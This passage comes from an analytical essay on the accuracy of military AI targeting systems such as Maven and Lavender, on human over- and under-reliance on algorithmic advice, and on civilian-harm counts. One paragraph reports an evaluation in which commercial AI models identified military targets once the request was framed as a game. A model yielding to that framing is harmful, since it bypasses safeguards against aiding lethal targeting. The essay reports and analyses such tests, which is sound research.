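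The 90 per cent was the program's own estimate, not a measured success rate. This matters for deference because an officer with little time will want to check the uncertain cases and accept the rest, which here would have let the errors through. A wrong probability also makes the threshold rule unreliable. A commander who considers a wrongful strike twice as bad as a missed target should attack only when the probability is above 0.67, so a reported 0.9 would justify an attack even if the true probability were 0.25.

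Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not want the Air Force to give up on such software. Developers of driverless cars can fix a similar fault by filming more pedestrians from more angles. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to get, so researchers increasingly train algorithms on artificial images. Simpson did not say how many images the test used, what counted as a correct answer or how well analysts did with the overhead view. The case shows how far an algorithm's performance can fall, but not that people would have done better.

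The concern has continued since this program ended. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, said that small changes in input can substantially change a statistical system's output. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Chapa urged policymakers to ask what happens when a system fails in a particular operational environment. An enemy can cause such changes on purpose. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". Testing software on vehicles parked in the open therefore provides little evidence of how it will perform once crews cover them with nets.

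### Maven's accuracy, from Somalia to Iran

Project Maven has a longer public record than most targeting software, and its early results were poor. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, recounts that the team first deployed its algorithms in Somalia, by the end of 2017. The special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped at times, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of the software's detections were wrong.

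Software can find people whom analysts overlook even when most of its detections are mistakes. Such software is useful for telling analysts where to look again, but it would be a terrible source to defer to. Maven's early record contradicts one prominent member of its team, who told Manson, in an argument about friendly fire, that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

In 2024 Bloomberg published a direct comparison of soldiers and Maven. According to a summary by Nordot, a news platform, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the same report, describes the task as identifying objects, not just tanks. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the software did worse in other environments.

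These figures favour people, but they appear to be sensitivities. A commander would also want to know precision, which depends on how often the soldiers and the algorithm mistook other things for tanks. A fair comparison in snow would need the soldiers' score in snow, since snow can hide a tank from people too.

A system that recognises targets less accurately than soldiers may still help them. If soldiers find 84 per cent of tanks and Maven finds 60 per cent, and their misses are unrelated, together they will find about 94 per cent. The real figure would be lower because both will often miss the same well-hidden tank, and the combined list would also include the false alarms of both. The 2024 figures therefore support using Maven to look for tanks that soldiers miss, but not preferring its answer to a soldier's.

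Official accounts since then have mostly described speed. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's detections from imagery, said that the delay before Maven detected a new object had fallen by 80 per cent. Defense One (2025) reported that he partly credited work to improve the models' accuracy and efficiency. According to Breaking Defense (2025), he also said that in an exercise one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* refers to "high accuracy" but gives no figure.

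*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Staff use the platform to view data, compare weapons and order strikes, but separate recognition models supply many of the detections on its map. An error in identification can therefore come from a different model than an error in weapon matching, and a score for the whole platform would not show which model needs repair.

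CSIS also describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. It says the platform speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. The productivity gain is still real, and analysts who no longer spend their day assembling data could use the time to check it.

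Staff may not have enough time to check the targets. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson also thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding. If 95 per cent of the targets were correct in both cases, the number of errors would rise from 50 to 250 a day. If staff could properly check only 1,000 targets a day, about 200 of those errors would be among the 4,000 unchecked targets.

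The number of Maven Smart System users has also grown, to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This growth could reflect better accuracy, but people also adopt software because it saves them work. *MWI Autonomy Papers 2*, a January 2026 collection from the Modern War Institute, says that algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

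Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. This lack of evidence is a fair reply to anyone who claims that it did, but it doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. One of Shabibi's cases shows why the measure of accuracy has to match the decision being made. In Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a survivor of the resulting strike said that its occupants were farm labourers. A test of vehicle detection would count this as a success even if the strike hit civilians.

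### What Lavender's 90 per cent measured

The most disputed accuracy figure comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved its general use.

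The 90 per cent is a precision, because the staff sampled only people the system had selected. It differs from the 90 per cent accuracy in the example of the town and is much harder to achieve. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so a system with a specificity of 90 per cent would have marked more than 220,000 people who weren't militants. If Lavender marked 37,000 people, the highest number the officers reported, and was right about 90 per cent of them, it wrongly marked 3,700. That implies a specificity of about 99.8 per cent, which is less impressive than it looks because many residents, such as small children, are easy to rule out.

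The check had two strengths. It used the actual population during the war, whereas the Air Force program failed when its sensor and angle changed. The sample was also large enough, since the margin of error with 300 people would be only about three percentage points either way. The checkers' standard for a correct identification is a bigger problem.

A person can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. One officer asked whether someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left it, counted as an operative. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The data also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the checkers approved 270 of 300 people, but a stricter reviewer rejected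 45 of those as police or civil defence workers, precision would fall from 90 to 75 per cent without any change to the software.

Loose labels also affect people outside those groups, because a system trained to treat a civil defence worker's pattern of calls as suspicious will give higher ratings to other civilians with similar patterns. The officers described such errors with militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

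The number of people marked depended on the threshold. A senior officer, identified only as B., said that superiors demanded more targets and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. said the total kept changing as the army moved its threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and that at times the broader definition included police and civil defence workers. Under the threshold rule, a commander should lower the threshold when wrongful strikes matter less or missed targets matter more, not because the list of names has run out.

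Lowering the threshold also makes the original 90 per cent figure out of date. Suppose that 20,000 people are above the first threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants. Lowering it adds another 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants. Precision across the whole list falls to 76 per cent, and 8,800 people are wrongly marked, compared with the 3,700 expected if precision had stayed at 90 per cent. The army could have tracked this change by taking a new sample each time it moved the threshold.

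Correctly naming a target doesn't ensure that a strike hits that person. According to the investigation, another system tracked people to their homes, and officers sometimes attacked a house when the target was not there. People in Gaza often changed phones or gave them to relatives, so the tracked phone could belong to a target's son or brother. If the name, the phone and the location are each right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right 73 per cent of the time.

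Some officers defended the system. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Arkin's argument about anger. This is a serious reason for deference, but the sample check did not measure how often soldiers would have been wrong about the same people. In earlier wars, officers had assembled the evidence on a few dozen senior commanders one at a time. They could not have done this for 37,000 people, so without Lavender there might have been far fewer strikes on junior members, rather than the same number with more human errors.

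### The Israeli military's denials

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

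In its statement, the military does not appear to deny the investigation's claim that it uses digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, as *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out. +972 Magazine also obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. The officer described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. That description is hard to reconcile with the denial, unless the military meant a different system or does not regard ranking people as identifying them.

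*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, acknowledges that outsiders can't fully settle the matter without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That is a reason to doubt the tools' outputs, but it doesn't give an error rate to compare with the reported 90 per cent.

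The time reviewers spent on each person is also in dispute. B. described spending about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because any woman on the list was assumed to be an error. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and say that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

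Both accounts may be true of different officers or different weeks, and a directive that requires an independent examination does not prove that every officer carried one out. If analysts examined each case properly, the 90 per cent describes a first list from which they could remove many of the errors, as the analyst did in the town, but if they checked only whether the target was a man, every man wrongly marked remained on the list. The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer would not support the figure either, because commanders who accept lower confidence will also get lower precision.

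### What newer models may have changed

The figures for Somalia, the Air Force test, the tanks and Lavender come from systems that armed forces used between 2017 and early 2024. Vision and language models have improved greatly since then, so these results are poor evidence of how accurate a system built in late 2026 would be, though they are better evidence of how a test can mislead.

Better models could fix some of these faults. A vision model trained on images from more angles and climates should cope better with overhead views or snow. Maven also combines ordinary images with radar and infrared, which can help when cloud hides a target from one sensor. A former chief technology officer of Maven at the NGA, cited by CSIS, says language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. A single detection of a truck may be ambiguous, but a record of the same truck delivering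 bread every morning is much less so.

Language models can also use information that an image classifier doesn't receive. After American forces hit a school in Iran in 2026, some targeting experts hoped that software could compare target databases with services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Such a check could help even if the model were worse than an analyst at interpreting images, because its task would be to detect disagreements between records.

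The same models bring new kinds of error. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI now often produces plausible false outputs rather than obvious failures. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report prepared with AI wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and that the US military began planning a response. One case doesn't establish an error rate, and people write false reports too. But an analyst can see at a glance that a box on a screen surrounds a tractor, while checking a fluent report about a ship's cargo means going back to the sources.

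Public testing has begun to include commercial models. In *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, Terrill (November 2026) reported on an evaluation by the company Vals AI. About half of the models identified targets when first asked, and almost all did when told it was for a game. Those results measure whether a model will comply. To find out whether it identifies targets more reliably than a trained analyst, an evaluator would have to give both the same recent images, with known answers and a realistic share of buses, tractors and farm labourers.

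## How people use correct and incorrect recommendations

Comparing a model's accuracy with an analyst's doesn't show how well the analyst will review the model's recommendations. Supporters of deference expect analysts to override correct recommendations, a habit psychologists call algorithm aversion, while critics expect them to approve incorrect ones, which is called automation bias. The same person can have both habits, so an experiment has to measure them separately.

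### Advice that is right half the time

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone missions, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 Americans online. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants answered from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

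The robot's advice was random, and it disagreed half the time whether the participant was right or wrong. When it disagreed, the students changed their answer 58 per cent of the time and the online participants 67 per cent. The students' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but after a disagreement their final answers were right only 54 per cent of the time. For the online group the figures were 65 and 41 per cent. Hardly anyone changed an answer the robot agreed with, so accuracy over the whole mission fell by about half as much, roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group.

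Random advice will lower the accuracy of people who follow it if they do better than chance on their own. For every 100 disagreements, the students were right at first in 72 and wrong in 28. If they had changed 58 per cent of their right answers and 58 per cent of their wrong ones, they would have lost 42 right answers and corrected 16 wrong ones, leaving 46 right. They actually finished with 54 right because they changed wrong answers more often than right ones.

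The experiment therefore measures how far people trust an adviser of unknown quality, not how much good advice would help them. Suppose the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes had been unrelated to the students'. If they had again changed 58 per cent of the answers it disputed, their accuracy would have risen from 72 to about 82 per cent, whereas always following the robot would have given them 90. People who change their answers at that rate defer too often to the robot in the experiment and not often enough to the more accurate one. Participants also had little chance of working out which kind they had, because nobody told them whether their answers were right, and a robot with 90 per cent accuracy would have agreed with them on about eight trials out of 12 instead of six.

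People who changed their answers had been less confident in them at first, at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. They were also less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real target identification, and they recommend testing soldiers on more realistic decisions.

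### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task that participants could at least partly check for themselves. Their survey asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer in each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

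People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, those who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed but not enough to see the limits. These rates count every change of answer, so they show which group was most easily influenced but not whether the changes made its answers worse.

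The 23 per cent is much lower than the rates in the drone experiments partly because it is a share of all trials, while those rates cover only the trials in which the adviser disagreed with the first answer. Random advice contradicts a first answer only about half the time, and people rarely change an answer when the adviser agrees with it. Over all trials, participants in the drone experiments changed about 30 and 35 per cent of their answers.

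Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft survey in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the main comparison, the cadets changed 6.5 per cent of their answers and the civilians 11.6 per cent. The cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the survey described the adviser as well tested, and 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still being tested. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made no significant difference to them.

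The paper's summary tables give higher rates for what seems to be the same measure, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians. These are averages over the rounds in which participants received advice. Including the rounds without advice, when nobody could change an answer, would lower them only to about 12 and 20 per cent, which is not enough to explain the difference between the two sets of figures. The paper does not explain it. In both sets, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians did.

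Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the wings and tail against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are of all cases, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

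The much higher rates reported for algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, are probably misleading. The paper counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. It reports 516 cases for the cadets, which is about the number expected if 236 people each played five easy rounds and 44 per cent of those rounds came with AI advice, so the cases seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would cover only people whose first answer was wrong and who then received correct advice.

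The result on automation bias is more reliable, and it suggests that the cadets resisted bad advice better than similar civilians. The reason is less clear. The researchers point to West Point's training, including its courses on AI, but a participant's background in AI had no detectable effect after they adjusted for other differences. They surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and public experience of AI changed a great deal in between. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

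The cadets' greater trust in well-tested advisers is also justified only if the description of the testing is accurate. In this survey, the adviser described as "tested" was right no more often than the other. An officer who relies on such descriptions would rightly trust a good system, but would also have trusted the Air Force program that reported 90 per cent confidence but was right about a quarter of the time.

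### Israeli soldiers and a copy of a targeting system

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. Its researchers built a close copy of a decision support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, or distrust of the software, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. *AI for Military Support*, an August 2026 post on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, drew attention to the paper.

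Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when the software did. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes.

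This is important evidence against that assumption, but a gap in approval between two sources does not show that either group decided correctly. If the software's recommendations are less reliable than the officers', more caution is sensible. If both are equally reliable, soldiers may be too sceptical of the software or too trusting of their colleagues. Removing the gap is an improvement only if the extra strikes soldiers then approve are justified.

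The participants also knew that nobody would die. They had no commander demanding more targets and had not spent weeks approving recommendations that seemed fine. Their caution is hard to reconcile with the officer's account of spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. But both could be true of the same army, since people may distrust a system in a study and still approve its output at the end of a long shift.

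Some people may also ignore the software. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The results suggested that people sometimes give a tool's data no weight, contrary to what most researchers assume. The armed force then pays for the system but gets only the reviewer's unaided accuracy, because the reviewer neither misjudges the recommendations nor benefits from them.

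### Advice that is usually right

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 126 people who steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. In earlier studies of the task, people without help had been right about half the time. An algorithm that highlighted the ship most likely to be doing so was right 87 per cent of the time, and people who used it were right 75 per cent of the time.

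The participants' choices matched the algorithm's 87 per cent of the time overall and 71 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Per 100 trials, they agreed with about nine of its 13 wrong recommendations and rejected about nine of its 87 correct ones. Some participants who agreed with a wrong recommendation may have reached the same conclusion independently, because a ship that happened to move suspiciously could fool both them and the algorithm.

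The standard review of such experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed every difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much performance varies. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

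The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from a single experiment show this pattern, and the ship task also fits it.

| Task | People alone | Algorithm alone | People using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
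| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying a hostile ship | About 50% | 87% | 75% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the algorithm. Someone who knows birds can see when the software has confused two species, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling an algorithm that sorts them. If targeting follows this pattern, soldiers who recognise tanks better than Maven did in 2024 should gain from combining its recommendations with their own judgment. Crews whose plans are viable half as often as those of the best DASH 3 tool would be more likely to make the tool's plans worse by changing them.

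Newer AI has not removed the problem. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

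When the law requires a person to make targeting decisions, the fair comparison is between people who have an algorithm's help and people who don't, and in both reviews that comparison favors using AI. The finding that people with an algorithm do worse than the algorithm alone matters for tasks such as assigning interceptors, where a force could let the software act by itself.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 review, explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference, but in the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when its answers came with explanations. In the ship task, explanations increased trust but not accuracy. Participants who received them followed wrong recommendations 74 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent without them, a difference that could be chance. The Israeli study found that explanations reduced aversion, which would be helpful if the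 system is good but harmful if it is bad.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. The 2026 update found better results where they handled different parts of a task, although the comparison was exploratory and those experiments may have differed in other ways. In targeting, software might measure an aircraft's speed and course while a person finds out whether an airliner is due.

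### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Writers on automation often contrast two military disasters. In the first, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. By their account, the crew overruled Aegis, the ship's combat system, which had rightly classed the plane as civilian.

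According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the crew misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. They believed the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter, possibly to attack, but it was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the mistake in the first public account. He said the aircraft had been diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, whereas the investigation found that it was climbing at 10,000 feet.

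In this version, the crew misread correct measurements, which is different from rejecting a correct recommendation. Software that turned the measurements into a plain warning that the aircraft was climbing might have helped if the crew had believed it. The case supports the argument for deference in one respect, because people under severe stress added an error that was not in the data.

On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the system misclassified the jet and its operators fired. A second Patriot accident that year killed one more person. Horowitz and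 Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to faulty automation and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

Even the Tornado case involved more than excessive trust. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, presented the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings to Parliament and said that no single cause was to blame. The jet's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. The battery was following its rules for self-defence, but the inquiry criticised the criteria for classifying targets, the firing doctrine and the crew's training. If the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, hesitating could have killed the operators. They had a wrong classification, no friendly signal to contradict it and very little time, so their approval was hardly an independent check.

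Neither disaster shows how often people improve or worsen a machine's output, because inquiries follow accidents, and nobody investigates the cases in which a crew correctly decided not to fire on an airliner.

### When review adds information

How selective a reviewer has to be depends on how good the recommendations are. Suppose that a share *q* of an algorithm's yes-or-no answers is right, and that the reviewer rejects a share *w* of the wrong ones and a share *r* of the right ones. To raise accuracy, more than half of the rejections must be right, which requires:

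$$(1-q)\,w > q\,r, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{w}{r} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If an algorithm is right 60 per cent of the time, a reviewer must be at least 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one to avoid lowering accuracy. The required ratio rises to nine when the algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time, and to about 32 at 97 per cent. In the ship task, the algorithm was right 87 per cent of the time, so people needed a ratio of nearly seven. In practice they needed a higher one, because they also had to pick the right ship after rejecting a wrong recommendation. They rejected about 29 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 11 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of less than three.

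A reviewer who rejects answers at random has a ratio of one and lowers the accuracy of any algorithm that is right more than half the time. A reviewer who approves everything changes no answers and adds delay. To do better, a person needs some way to tell wrong answers from right ones. Participants in the aircraft survey could compare a tail with a picture, but those in the drone experiment had only a fading memory of a symbol. Officers who only look again at the software's summary will usually repeat its mistakes, so they need information that the algorithm lacks.

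The required ratio falls if the reviewer can only cancel attacks and wrongful strikes count for more than missed targets. Suppose 97 per cent of the recommended targets are real and a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed target. To reduce the total harm, the reviewer then needs to be just over three times as likely to cancel a wrongful strike as a justified one, instead of 32 times if both errors counted equally. If only 90 per cent of the targets are real, accuracy is below the 0.91 threshold for that weighting, and even cancelling at random does slightly more good than harm.

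Better algorithms make reviewing harder because their errors are rarer, so the reviewer has to be more selective, and because people become less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The drone and aircraft experiments could not reproduce this, because half their advice was wrong and participants committed to an answer before seeing any of it. An officer who opens a list of recommended targets has usually formed no view of them and may have gone weeks without finding a mistake, so the experiments probably understate how much the machine's answer would influence that officer.

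## Whether algorithmic targeting has reduced civilian harm

If people and algorithms together make fewer targeting errors than people made alone, armed forces should be killing fewer civilians by mistake. Testing this requires knowing how often strikes killed civilians before armed forces used algorithms. Official American counts are a poor guide, because investigators who visited the bombed sites found far more deaths.

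### How often strikes killed civilians before AI

The most thorough check is *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), which examined the American-led air war against Islamic State (ISIS) in northern Iraq. The two journalists visited all 103 air strike sites in three areas the group had controlled, interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after. They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian. By the coalition's own figures, the rate was one in 157, or 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq.

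Iraqi aircraft had also bombed these areas, so coalition analysts compared the sites with their strike log. They classed 30 as probable coalition strikes because the log had a strike within 50 metres. Six of the 30, again one in five, had killed civilians, at least 21 in total. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 8 per cent, but even that is about 12 times the official rate.

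The official rate covers all of Iraq, including strikes far from any town, while Khan and Gopal studied places where people lived. Applying their rate of one in five to the whole campaign could therefore overstate the harm, although they also left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths. Comparing death counts within one town avoids this problem. They found that air strikes had killed 43 civilians in about a square mile of central Qaiyara. The coalition had acknowledged one death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force had acknowledged none.

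Official counts of civilian deaths are also lower than independent estimates in Somalia, where the United States has fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for more than a decade. After a strike near El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, according to The Intercept (2019). The Intercept (2020) reported that the command still counted those two as the only civilian casualties of hundreds of strikes and raids. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm from military action, estimates in *US Forces in Somalia* that American forces have killed 91 to 167 civilians there since 2007, compared with the five that the US military has confirmed.

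The military has occasionally overcounted too. Its report for 2020 accepted responsibility for 50 deaths from earlier years, but The Intercept (2021) found that allied aircraft had carried out most of the strikes that caused them.

Official reporting of civilian deaths has not steadily improved since AI arrived. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The Pentagon also maintained that its attacks on boats had killed no civilians, and government officials interviewed by Turse for *Total Whitewash* (2026) called its report a "joke". Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025 but has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*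 (2026). Comparing official death counts from before and after AI therefore partly measures changes in what the military admits.

### How much of the harm came from misidentification

An algorithm that identifies targets better can prevent only the civilian deaths caused by misidentification, and estimates of the share of deaths with this cause differ widely. Lewis (2018), an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. For example, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

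*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. Khan and colleagues at the New York Times also visited strike sites and reached different conclusions from the military about the causes.

| Cause | In the Pentagon's records | At the sites the Times visited |
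|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Failing to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases, nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |

The two causes overlap, so the shares of deaths and injuries add up to more than 100 per cent. The way the military investigated probably explains part of the difference between the columns. Its assessors interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases and relied heavily on video. Someone who looked like a fighter to the analyst before the strike may also look like one to the assessor afterwards. Lewis and a colleague had warned in a 2018 study that the military would undercount misidentification when it had few troops on the ground.

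These shares limit what better identification could achieve by itself. If misidentification causes a third of the casualties and an algorithm prevents half of those, total casualties would fall by a sixth. With Lewis's estimate for Afghanistan, they would fall by a quarter. In more than half of the cases the military accepted, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the weapon was on its way, so identifying the target more accurately would not have saved them.

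One strike in Khan and Gopal's article shows how the error can begin before anyone looks at an image. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, killing four members of the family. An intelligence source had apparently confused Razzo's house with a nearby military compound, which ISIS had occupied and then abandoned. A drone filmed the property for a total of 95 minutes over three days. The analysts saw men opening a gate, but no weapons and no women or children outdoors. They took this as consistent with an ISIS headquarters, although women rarely went out under ISIS rule and most of the filming took place in intense afternoon heat.

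The analysts fitted the evidence to their expectations, a habit Arkin hopes machines will avoid. An algorithm that judged only the footage might have found nothing suspicious. But if it had also received the source's report that the house was a headquarters, it could have made the same mistake.

Other kinds of software might protect civilians more than better target recognition would. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, which draws on an analysis of several thousand incidents, proposes tools that would detect civilians arriving late, learn what normal civilian activity looks like, or warn analysts that they had lost track of one vehicle and were following another. It considers how such tools might have helped avert the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, including an aid worker, and which Hathaway and Khan (2024) also discuss in *"Mistakes"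 in War*. The CNA researchers also found that armed forces were not seeking new equipment for the purpose of protecting civilians. The record of AI in war therefore mostly covers software for finding and attacking targets, and it provides little evidence of what protective software could do.

### Somalia before and after Maven

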